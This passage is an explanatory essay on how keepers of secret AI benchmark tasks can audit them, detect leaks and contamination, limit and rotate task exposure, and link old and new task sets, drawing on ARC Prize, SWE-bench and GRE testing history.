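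Developers also take a risk when they can't see the tasks. Google couldn't see AVERI's questions about weapons or Gemini's answers. Anthropic stores prompts for monitoring, which an enclave would prevent. Developers will therefore probably offer enclave tests only to evaluators they trust.

### Who checks the hidden tasks?

The better a keeper hides its tasks, the harder it is for anyone else to find mistakes in them. Suppose 10 of the 200 answer keys are wrong. A perfect model would score at most 95%, and nobody outside would know why. The routine check with the reference model wouldn't reveal the mistakes either, because the same wrong keys were used to compute the 40% reference value.

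*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises two further objections to private tests that companies run with their own experts. These companies may have the leading AI developers as clients, which gives them a reason to grade those developers' models generously. Their experts may also favour models trained on the company's own data. This second bias seems plausible wherever people judge the quality of an answer, since experts who wrote a model's training examples will probably like answers in the same style. It should matter less for tasks that a program grades as pass or fail.

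Disclosure and funding rules can reduce conflicts of interest. Disclosing from the start that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath would have helped. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pool money for audits, or that companies could pay for an auditor they aren't allowed to choose.

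An independent reviewer can look for errors without seeing the whole set. Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor inspect a random sample of tasks. If 100 random tasks are all sound, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the set is sound, with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. The keeper's set has 200 tasks, so the auditor would see half of them. A smaller sample also works fairly well because the set is small. If 11 or more of the 200 tasks are faulty, an auditor who reads 50 has at least a 96% chance of finding one. The auditor should not work for a developer.

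A dishonest keeper could show the auditor good tasks and use bad ones in the tests. The keeper can rule this out by publishing a hash of every task in advance. The auditor can then check that the 50 tasks match their published hashes, and an enclave can check all 200 during a test without revealing them. The keeper should add random text to each task before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a short task and confirm the guess by comparing hashes. The hashes prove only that the tasks haven't changed, so somebody still has to judge whether they are any good.

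*Hashmarks* (2023) publishes the questions and hashes only the answers. This lets outsiders criticise the questions, but it wouldn't suit the keeper, because developers could solve the questions and train on them.

An auditor can also learn about the tasks without reading any. Rajore and colleagues suggest running an audit program inside the enclave and releasing only its result. The program could, for example, count duplicate tasks or use a strong model to look for doubtful answer keys. The researchers acknowledge that these audits may miss problems, and that private test sets can make research harder for people without access.

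The fullest check comes after the keeper retires and publishes the tasks. Anyone can then compare them with the old hashes, look for errors in the answer keys and, if the keeper saved the models' replies, correct every past score. But a developer may have relied on a wrong score to release a model long before then.

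## How can one tell that a secret set has been compromised?

A keeper who waits until the tasks are retired to check whether they were compromised may publish misleading scores for years. Suppose a new model passes 55% of the keeper's 200 tasks, and its predecessor passed 40%. The new model may be better, but it may also have trained on 50 leaked tasks, be the luckiest of many variants, or have benefited from a change in the evaluator's procedure. The score looks the same in all four cases, so the keeper needs other evidence.

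| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with a fresh twin set | Any large gain that doesn't carry over to new tasks | Small gains, and heavy practice on tasks of the same kind |
| Probe the model for memorised details | Tasks that the model can partly recite | Tasks it learned but can't recite, and adaptive overfitting |
| Plant markers in the tasks | Training on the marked material | Copies that lack the marker, and adaptive overfitting |
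| Re-run frozen reference models | A changed procedure | Anything that affects only newer models |

### Comparing with a twin set

A twin set comes from the same source as the original and matches it in difficulty. If the new model passes 55% of the old tasks but only 40% of 200 twin tasks, the gap is about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. If only ten tasks had leaked, the model would have gained about 3 points, which would not look unusual to the keeper.

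The twin must be fairly comparable to the secret set. Braun (2026) proposes a strict standard in *Excess Separability*: if nothing has leaked, someone who reads only the text of a task should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. The surest way to meet this standard is to write 400 tasks and split them at random before testing any model. A keeper who forgot to do this can commission a matched set later. GSM1k, a twin for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, was matched to the original on how often people solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Tasks chosen only because they are newer make a poor twin, because they usually differ in topic and style as well.

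Even a good twin may be a little easier or harder than the original. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by running a group of reference models on both sets and fitting a curve that predicts a model's score on one from its score on the other. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the twin should score 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so they put the false gain at 35 points. They tried the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. It caught 98% of the models whose gains should not have carried over to new questions, against 71% for the best competing method. (Their benchmarks had up to 2,000 questions.)

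Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score gain that doesn't generalise, whatever caused it. A developer who picks the best of many variants by benchmark score can therefore fail their test without having seen any of the tasks. None of the other tests in the table can detect contamination of this kind.

Comparing several models can help distinguish a leak from a difference in difficulty. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which AI agents use software tools, split at random into a public half and a private half. Of 20 models, 19 did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. When nearly every model does better on one half, that half may just be easier. A keeper who looked at only one model might have suspected a leak, because the standard error of a gap is about 3 points with 500 tasks in each half. The difference between developers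 is the suspicious part. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points, compared with 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's.

Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination. That seems right, since models from one company tend to fail the same tasks, and a random split can favour one company by chance. On another benchmark, *GIM* (2026), public and private ability estimates correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model stood out as doing much better on the public tasks.

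Using a twin also exposes it. A keeper who sends the twin to a developer's API for every new model will soon have two sets whose secrecy is in doubt, so the keeper should use the twin sparingly, and in an enclave if possible.

### ARC Prize's public and hidden puzzles

When an outside team submits a system for verification, ARC Prize compares the system's results on the hidden Semi-Private puzzles with its results on a public set that anyone can study. ARC Prize accepts the score only if the two results are close enough.

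| Version | Largest accepted difference | Set with the higher expected score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Neither, as difficulty is closely matched |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-Private |

The ARC-AGI-2 limit is very tight for the number of puzzles. Each set has 120, so for a model that passes half of them, the standard error of the difference is

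√(0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points. If the sets were independent random draws from one population, about 64% of perfectly honest systems would miss the 3-point limit, and a gap would have to exceed 12.7 points to be statistically significant. ARC Prize used human testers to calibrate the puzzles, which probably reduces the variation, but puzzles that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

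*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a system that scored 76.11% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the Semi-Private ones. Its developer had tuned it on the public set and took the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The 3.2-point gap does rule out a very large false gain on the public puzzles, but its standard error at these pass rates is 5.6 points, so it is compatible with anything from no overfitting to quite a lot.

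A real leak can easily raise scores by too little to stand out from this noise. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on ordinary data mixed with three copies of six entire benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher than when trained on ordinary data alone. If a leak caused a gain of that size on one set of 120 tasks, a comparison with a clean twin of 120 would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time.

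The tolerances are also wide enough to miss a leak in the other direction. Suppose a system would score 8 points lower on the Semi-Private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than on the public ones without a leak. Leaked puzzles could raise its Semi-Private score by 18 points, and the difference would still be within the 10-point limit.

ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and hidden scores changes over time. It regards a narrowing gap as a possible warning, because the public puzzles are a twin that has already leaked. Suppose models that trained on the public puzzles score 60% on them and 50% on the hidden ones. If later models score 70% on both, the hidden puzzles may have leaked too. If the twin had not leaked, the keeper would look for a widening gap instead.

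But a gap can also narrow without a leak. Developers may have removed public puzzles from their training data. The gap also has to shrink as scores approach 100%, as the best ones now do on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, where the Semi-Private set is easier, a leak of that set would instead widen the expected gap.

In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the Semi-Private ones, while a newer system built on GPT-4o scored 42% and 43%. ARC Prize suggested that small sets, leaked data, solutions tuned to public examples, or uneven difficulty could explain why public scores were generally higher, but the scores alone were not enough to tell which was responsible.

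### Models that know the colours

Even a perfect twin can't detect a model that has practised the format so heavily that it does well on both sets.

ARC Prize's puzzles are grids of coloured squares, but models receive them as grids of numbers. The test prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or specify which colour each number stands for. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize uses these same colours for 3 and 6.

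The model had evidently learned a lot about ARC puzzles, but this doesn't mean it had seen the hidden ones. The public puzzles use the same colours and are widely copied online. *ARC Prize 2025* therefore distinguishes memorising particular tasks from "knowledge overfitting", in which a model has learned so much from similar public material that the hidden tasks are no longer very new to it. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately, or how many points it had added to the model's score.

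*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could compromise a secret set on purpose. A model generates puzzles in the ARC style, solves them and checks the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the next model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles and cover nearly every idea that the hidden ones use.

These gains carry over to fresh puzzles of the same kind, so they are not adaptive overfitting. Whether they count as cheating depends on what the test is for. If the keeper only wants to know whether a model can repair spreadsheets, practice on spreadsheets is legitimate. But ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems, and practice defeats that purpose. To detect such practice, a keeper has to test the same ability with a different kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making hidden tasks unlike the public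 ones for this reason, but doing so also makes the public tasks less useful as a comparison set.

### Probing for memorised tasks

A more direct approach is to question the model about what it has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) did this for a popular set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects, and the project's original human-written fix serves as the reference solution.

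OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, ID, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new information appeared. Another check was used to find cases in which GPT-5 had given away the answer, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

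All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence from the description, and produced the exact fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received little more than a task number, and gave details of both the problem and the fix, including the exact line numbers.

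GPT-5.2 had also revealed prior knowledge during ordinary testing. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added such a setting around that version.

SWE-bench Verified and the projects behind it were public, so the models could have learned a fix from a project's own website without seeing the benchmark. A secret set has no such public source, so if a model can recite the invented company names in task 117, somebody has almost certainly leaked the task. But OpenAI didn't report what share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model could recite, or how many points this added to its score. Braun also cites research showing that a model can memorise test items without using them to answer better.

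Each probe sends part of a task to the developer, so a keeper who copies OpenAI's procedure should use short fragments and never include the solution. The keeper should also try the same probes on a few tasks that no model has seen. If the model reproduces those equally well, its answers are only guesses.

A model's failure to recite a task is weak evidence that the task is still secret, since the model may have learned the solution without the wording. Researchers have therefore tried to detect training statistically. LLM Dataset Inference compares how well the model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text it has never seen. Another method, CoDeC, shows the model other examples from the same set. Such examples usually make unfamiliar text easier to predict, so if they don't help, the model may already have been trained on the set.

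Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. LLM Dataset Inference did well when it had a truly matched comparison set, but it wrongly concluded that the model OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two benchmarks, probably because the comparison questions differed slightly in style or difficulty. CoDeC gave similar scores to material a model had trained on and closely related material it hadn't. The tests mostly used one or two thousand texts per set, many more than the keeper's 200. The methods also need the model's word-by-word probabilities, which a commercial API may not provide.

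Braun instead looked for signs of memorisation in a model's internal activity. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for differences between the two sets. The method did not establish whether any model had memorised the material.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found a separate problem in the same set. It examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description left out, such as a function with a particular name, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

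That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If a model that had not been trained on the original fixes failed all of them, it could score at most 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further progress might come mostly from models that could meet the unstated requirements because they had been trained on the fixes. The faulty tests had become an unintended way to detect leaks, although a model can also pass one by a lucky guess.

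OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, but later retracted this advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the set's public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. A clean result on a memorisation probe therefore doesn't mean that the scores are sound.

### Planted markers

The keeper can also prepare for a leak by putting a recognisable marker in the tasks. The simplest is a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has trained on a file that contained the code. Honest developers also search their training data for canary strings so they can remove test material. Neither use works if someone copies a task without its code.

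A watermark, such as a pattern in the choice of words, is harder to remove because it is part of the task. The keeper could also vary harmless details, such as the names of invented companies, and send each developer a different version. The keeper could then trace a leaked copy to the developer who received it, but would have to check that the changes didn't make the task easier or harder.

In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) add phrases such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" to some multiple-choice questions. For each phrase, they pick an answer at random and label every question containing that phrase with it, regardless of which answer is correct. A model that trains on the file learns to give that answer whenever it sees the phrase, whereas a model that has never seen the file could only guess which answer goes with which phrase.

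The random choice makes it possible to calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. With B phrases and K possible answers, the chance that a clean model's most common answer matches the planted one for at least t phrases is

Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

With eight phrases and ten possible answers, the chance of matching at least seven by luck is about one in 1.4 million. Cheng and colleagues tested five models on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Every model matched at least seven of the eight phrases after training on the marked file, and at most one before.

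A set of 200 tasks has room for fewer markers. The keeper could mark 20 tasks, putting each of four phrases on five tasks, but would have to leave those 20 out of the score. If each task had ten possible answers, a clean model would match at least three of the phrases by chance about 0.37% of the time. Agent tasks rarely have ten lettered answers, so the keeper would need to sort results by another feature, such as the name a model gives to a file.

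Cheng and colleagues' guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't promise to catch every model that trained on the file, since a developer might remove the markers or train in a way that weakens them. The markers also have to be in the file before it leaks. Most importantly for a secret set, the method works only if the model trains on the planted answers. It would therefore miss tasks taken from API logs, which normally lack the answer key, but would work better for a file stolen from the keeper's own computers.

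### Re-running frozen models

Before blaming a developer for a surprising score, the keeper should check whether the test procedure has changed, since this can shift scores greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry notes forward as it plays. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize labels the two results separately. If a keeper had switched harnesses without noticing, the 37-point jump would have looked like a major leak.

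The routine check with the frozen reference model guards against this. If that model still scores about 40%, a general change in the procedure is unlikely to explain the new model's 55%. If it has risen to 50%, the keeper should suspect the procedure before suspecting the developer, unless the reference model can search the web for leaked answers. A repeat run has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the check can detect shifts of more than about 4 points.

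A stable reference score doesn't rule out a leak, or the possibility that a change in the test procedure affected the new model's score. An adapter written for one company's latest models may have no effect on an old model, so the keeper should also run the new model with the old harness. The reference model also has to remain available, which is easiest to ensure if its weights are public.

### Gains too small to detect

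In the earlier example, a developer releases the best of 20 similar variants, which scores about 43.6% although its true pass rate is 40%. Probes and markers detect nothing because the model has memorised nothing. The frozen reference model still scores 40%, as expected.

Only a comparison with the twin set could reveal the false gain of 3.6 points, and with 200 tasks in each set, the difference would be statistically significant only about 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the keeper would need about 2,900 tasks in each set. At $5 per task, testing one model on both sets would cost $29,000. Matching the sets more closely would reduce the number of tasks needed, but nobody has shown by how much for agent tasks.

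Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because they are all tested on the same two sets. If the old set happens to be 3 points easier than the twin for modern models, the results look the same as if every developer had gained 3 points through adaptation. Older reference models can correct for this only if the same tasks are hard for them.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still better evidence than statistical detection. For adaptation, the equivalent would be a record of every score a developer received and what the developer changed in response. The keeper already knows which scores it released.

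## How often should tasks be replaced, and how is the scale kept?

A keeper who waits for proof of a leak will usually wait too long, because a false gain of a few points on 200 tasks is hard to detect. It is safer to rotate tasks, retiring them according to a plan and replacing them with new ones. But new tasks cost money to write, and every replacement makes scores harder to compare from year to year, so the keeper wants to use each task for as long as is safe.

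### How quickly exposure adds up

Suppose each use of the set has the same small chance, q, of exposing any given task, meaning that later models train on the task and learn to solve it. If the uses are independent, a task survives m of them with probability (1 − q)^m. The exposed share of the set is then

1 − (1 − q)^m

A model with a true pass rate of p would have passed some of the exposed tasks anyway, so its score rises by only

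(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − q)^m]

If the keeper tolerates an error of 3 percentage points for a model whose true pass rate is 40%, up to ten of the 200 tasks (5%) can be exposed.

| Chance that one use exposes a given task | Uses before the error passes 3 points | Error after 50 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 55 points |
| 1% | 5 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 512 | 0.3 |

Nobody knows which row applies. The value of q must depend on the developer, the contract and the route by which the tasks reach the model, and no one seems to have published a measurement of it for any AI benchmark. The formula is still useful for comparing plans, but it can't show that 50 uses are safe.

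The model also assumes that tasks leak one at a time. A stolen file would expose all 200 at once. If each use carries a 1% chance of such a leak, the average error after five uses is still about 3 points, but that average reflects a 5% chance of a 60-point error and a 95% chance of none. An error that large is at least easy to notice. The keeper then has to decide what chance of a ruined set is acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that such leaks happen in fewer than 1% of uses, the keeper would need about 300 uses without one, and would have to be sure of noticing any leak.

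If tasks leak one at a time, staggering the replacements saves a lot of work. With q at 1%, replacing the whole set after every five uses takes 40 new tasks per use, while retiring the oldest ninth after each use takes only about 22. Each task is then used nine times, but most of the set has always been used fewer times than that, and the error stays just under 3 points. If the whole set leaks, though, eight ninths of the leaked tasks would still be in it at the next use, so the keeper also needs a complete spare set.

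### The GRE in 1994

Educational testing ran into this problem when exams moved to computers. The paper version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require, was given four times a year with new questions each time. The computerised version ran almost every day, so its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), had to reuse questions. In The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993), the Princeton Review, a test-coaching company, warned that if many students took the test on one day, together they would see a large share of its questions.

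A year later another coaching company, Kaplan, tried it. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that 20 Kaplan employees each took the test once, remembered what they could, and together recovered 70% to 80% of the questions. (The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* puts the number of test-takers at 22, in nine cities.) If 20 sittings recovered 75% of the questions, the exposure formula gives a rough estimate of about 6.7% for q, the probability that one sitting exposes a given question.

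ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of December and said it would show each question to a smaller proportion of students. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS would also add hundreds of questions, divide them into more pools and shuffle them more. A spokesman insisted that the existing pools were too large for anyone to have cheated by memorising. But *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group that monitors standardised tests, describes a later deposition by ETS's president, Nancy Cole. She conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage, and that the tests Kaplan's people took had overlapped heavily.

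Cole had also pointed out that coaching companies made more money from paper tests, and that there was no evidence that any real candidate had cheated this way. ETS sued Kaplan, which eventually paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998). The keeper of AI calibration tasks might want a similar promise from developers.

### Limiting how often each question appears

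The GRE questions overlapped partly because the test was adaptive. An adaptive test picks each question to reveal as much as possible about the candidate, given the answers so far. The US military's entrance test, the CAT-ASVAB, is also adaptive. It starts with the same ability estimate for every candidate, so without some restriction everyone would get the same first question and one of two second questions. An early version chose the first question at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on, but it still overused the best questions.

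Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) describes a better method, named Sympson-Hetter after its inventors:

1. Set a maximum exposure rate r, such as one third of candidates.
2. Simulate the test on 1,900 imaginary candidates, and record the share S for whom it selects each question.
3. If S is greater than r, give the question a probability K = r/S. Otherwise set K to 1.
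4. Run the simulation again. When the test selects a question, show it with probability K, and otherwise move on to the next-best question.
5. Recalculate S and K, and repeat until the highest exposure rate settles near r.

If the test would select a question for 80% of candidates, for example, K is about 0.42, and only a third of candidates see it. One round of adjustment isn't enough, because holding back the best question makes the test select the second-best more often. In the arithmetic section, every simulated candidate saw the most-used question in the first round, 56% did in the second and 40% in the third, and the share then settled at about 36%. The limits reduced precision only slightly.

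An AI keeper could more simply give each model a random 50 of the 200 tasks. Each task would then be exposed only a quarter as often, and with q at 1% the set would last 20 uses instead of five. But the standard error of a new model's score would double from 3.5 points to 6.9, which adds more error than the 3 points the keeper is trying to prevent.

### Organised theft and question pools

Limits on exposure don't work well against people who cooperate. If a third of candidates see a question, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten thieves will see it. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) compared three ways of choosing questions and found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves came soon after a pool entered use. Early theft is worse because the stolen questions stay useful until the pool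 is retired. The most vulnerable method picked the most informative question, subject to Sympson-Hetter limits. This is probably because it limits the use of the most popular questions without spreading use evenly across the rest of the pool, so thieves can concentrate on a fairly small number.

Dividing the questions into several pools may help, depending on how the testing organisation uses them. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, work out when several pools are safer than one for tests that pick questions at random. Simple arithmetic shows that several pools aren't always safer. Suppose an organisation has 400 questions and gives each candidate 40 at random. Twenty thieves with perfect memories would collect about 88% of the questions. If the organisation makes four pools of 100 and assigns each candidate to one at random,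 the thieves still collect about 88% on average, because each of them still has a one in ten chance of seeing any given question. But if it switches to a new pool each month, thieves who all come in January learn nothing about February's questions.

Question pools need to be much larger than the tests drawn from them. *Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics* (Waugh, Walion and colleagues, 2019) was written for the US Air Force, whose members may take the same promotion exam four to seven times. It cites a rule of thumb that a pool should hold at least twice as many questions as the test, even if few people take the test and it is given only once a year. Another rule it cites, for adaptive tests, is eight to ten times as many. For a test of 200 tasks, the pool would need at least 400 tasks under the first rule and 1,600 to 2,000 under the second.

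Waugh and colleagues also suggest resting questions for a while and reshuffling the pools unpredictably. Rest helps against people, who forget questions or pass the exam and move on. It would help much less against AI developers, because a task that has entered a company's training data can stay there indefinitely. Resting an AI task only reduces the number of times its keeper sends it out.

### How AI benchmarks ration and renew their tasks

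ARC Prize releases a new version of its puzzles roughly once a year, so that it can test the best models on new tasks as the older tasks become more exposed. It also limits exposure by choosing which models to test, and warns developers not to use its tests to improve a model round by round. It tests commercial APIs only if they bring in more than $10 million a month, because it expects a company with that much business to need models that do well on more than ARC puzzles. Anyone who targets the hidden puzzles risks a permanent ban.

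ARC Prize lists 38 results from less than six months of 2026, a rate of about 85 a year. If each test had a 0.1% chance of exposing a given task, about 8% of the tasks would leak in a year, which would add 5 points to the score of a model that really passes 40%. At 1%, 57% of the tasks would leak and the score would be 34 points too high. There could also be more runs than results, because ARC Prize often repeats a test with the model set to reason for longer or shorter, and each repeat sends the tasks again.

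A stricter keeper could count only each developer's first score on a set, because the developer's later models may have trained on logged copies of the tasks. This would allow at most 14 of the 38 results, one for each developer. The keeper would also need a new set of tasks to tell whether a developer's second model was better than its first.

LiveBench, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions, relies more on novelty than on secrecy. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole benchmark would be replaced in about six months. They publish new questions only a month after first using them, which keeps about a sixth of the benchmark private at any time. The rest is a fair test only for models that haven't trained on it.

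After two updates, the models ranked almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation above 0.997, but their average score had fallen by about 1.2%. White and colleagues could tell that the questions had become harder because they had run the same models on both versions. They try to keep this affordable by limiting the leaderboard to 40 or 50 models and running those on about 200 questions a month.

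Truong and colleagues describe updates to SEAL, Scale AI's private benchmark, as irregular. This makes it harder for a developer to time a release to suit an old set, but also harder for a reader to know how much repeated use has compromised the current one. Kaggle doesn't need a replacement schedule because each contest has its own private test set.

### Calendar, use count or evidence

Replacing a task set every year is simple, and developers can plan for it. But the keeper would then replace a set after a year whether it had used the set five times or 85 times.

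Replacing tasks after a set number of uses fits the exposure model better than replacing them on a set date, and the keeper can weight each use by its risk. A run of an open-weight model on the keeper's own computers might count as zero, and a run through a new developer's API as one. A repeat run with a familiar developer should count for less than one. These weights are guesses, but any replacement date would also be a guess.

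The keeper could also wait for evidence of a leak before replacing tasks. In 2002 ETS learned that answers to the computerised GRE had appeared online. According to CBS News, ETS compared score changes in 40 countries, found a significant rise in only four, and announced that those four would return to the paper test. The decision affected more than 55,000 students a year. ETS could detect the rise because it had so many candidates to compare, whereas a keeper who tests a dozen new models a year has much less data.

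Tasks can also become easier without leaking, so a rising pass rate is easy to misread. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, points out that a question about HIV could have become easier between 1983 and 2006 because people had learned more about the subject. Similarly, a task that stumped every model last year may be easy now because models have improved. Zara also says that a test is compromised only if leaked questions inflate people's scores. One leaked task out of 200 adds only 0.3 points to the score of a model that gets 40%, so the keeper should replace the task but doesn't need to withdraw any results.

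Replacing tasks because models pass them would distort the scores. Suppose a model passes 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55%. The keeper becomes suspicious of 20 tasks the model passed and replaces them with new ones of ordinary difficulty. The model should pass 11 of those, which brings its total to 101, or 50.5%, a drop of 4.5 points even though the model is no worse. LiveBench retires its easiest questions early despite this kind of shift, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to stay difficult. A keeper who wants scores to mean the same thing from year to year should retire tasks by age or number of uses, unless there is real evidence that a particular task leaked.

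Counting uses therefore seems the best way to schedule routine replacement. The keeper should still set a final replacement date, because models become too capable for the tasks and software goes out of date even if nobody runs the test. Strong evidence of a leak should prompt replacement regardless of the count or the date.

### Generating tasks from templates

Rotation would be much cheaper if a computer could write the new tasks. Test publishers do this with templates, which Waugh and colleagues call parent items. A program fills the gaps in a template with different numbers, names or wrong answers to produce a family of similar questions. This works better for arithmetic than for reading comprehension.

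Several parts of LiveBench use the same approach. One program generates logic puzzles, while another adds common spelling mistakes to recent scientific abstracts for the model to correct. New abstracts appear all the time, so the supply of questions is practically endless.

A developer who sees a few questions generated from the same template can work out the template and generate thousands more for practice. The keeper should therefore count exposures of the template, not of each question. White and colleagues criticise an earlier project that changed the numbers in existing mathematics problems, because the new problems remained very similar to ones that models had probably trained on.

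Templates also make a set less precise than the same number of separately written tasks. Suppose a set has 200 tasks, ten from each of 20 templates. If a model always passes or fails all ten together, the set is no more informative than 20 separate tasks, and the standard error rises from 3.5 points to 11. In practice, a model will pass some versions and fail others. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 8 points. Using 200 templates once each would be more precise, but they would take about as much effort to write as 200 ordinary tasks.

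### Linking a new set to an old one

Suppose the keeper replaces all 200 tasks. The frozen reference model, which passed 40% of the old tasks, passes 34% of the new ones. This result is enough for checking evaluators, because 34% is the new set's reference value and a competent evaluator should get about that.

Comparing models takes more work because the keeper has to put scores from the old and new tasks on one scale, which testing specialists call linking. If a new model passes 46% of the new tasks and another model passed 48% of the old ones, adding the 6 points that the reference model lost would raise the new model's score to 52%. But the same adjustment would give a model that passes 95% of the new tasks a score of 101%.

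Item response theory, the standard mathematics of educational testing, avoids such results. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and says that the probability of a pass is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The slope, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same slope for every task.

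As a rough illustration, if we treat all the tasks in each set as equally difficult and set a to 1, the formula gives θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)). For the reference model, this is −0.41 on the old set and −0.66 on the new one, so the new set is harder by 0.26 (calculated before rounding). After adjusting for this difference, a model that passes 46% of the new tasks should pass about 52% of the old ones, as before, and a model that passes 95% of the new tasks should pass about 96% of the old ones.

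Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the keeper has to estimate b for each one from the results of several models. If every model passes a task, the keeper can tell that it is easy but not how easy. The models therefore need to cover a range of abilities.

### Why shared tasks wear out first

Linking requires something that stays the same while the set changes, either frozen models tested on both the old and new sets or tasks, called anchors, that appear in both. Anchors are convenient because the keeper can use results from current models without keeping old ones running.

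But an anchor has to stay in use after the other tasks are replaced. Suppose the keeper replaces most of the set after every five uses but keeps the same anchors through ten versions. With q at 1%, about 5% of the ordinary tasks will have leaked by the time they are replaced, and about 39% of the anchors will have leaked after 50 uses.

Leaked anchors also do more damage than other leaked tasks. Suppose the new set has 50 anchors and 150 new tasks, all equally difficult, and a new model's true pass rate is 40%. If its developer has trained on ten of the anchors, the model passes 26 of the 50, or 52%, but still passes only 40% of the new tasks. The keeper concludes that the new tasks are 12 points harder than the anchors and raises scores on the new tasks to compensate. Every later model gets this increase, even if its developer never saw a leaked task. Without any linking, ten leaked tasks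 in a set of 200 would have added 3 points to one developer's score. In school testing, *Influence of Item Pool Characteristics on Repeated Measures for Student Growth* (2014) similarly notes that overexposed questions can bias estimates of students' ability upwards.

The keeper can prevent this by estimating difficulty only from frozen models without web access, because a later leak can't raise their scores. If single runs vary by 2.2 points, as in the earlier example, running a reference model ten times on each set leaves only about 1 point of random error in the comparison. A bigger risk is that two sets that are equally hard for old models may not be equally hard for new ones. Using a range of frozen models, including some recent ones, would reduce this risk.

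Frozen models also wear out in their own way. As the tasks get harder, an old model eventually fails nearly all of them and can no longer show which set is harder. The keeper then has to use a chain, in which one group of models links the first set to the second, a later group links the second to the third, and so on. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error after nine links is

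2 × √9 = 6 points

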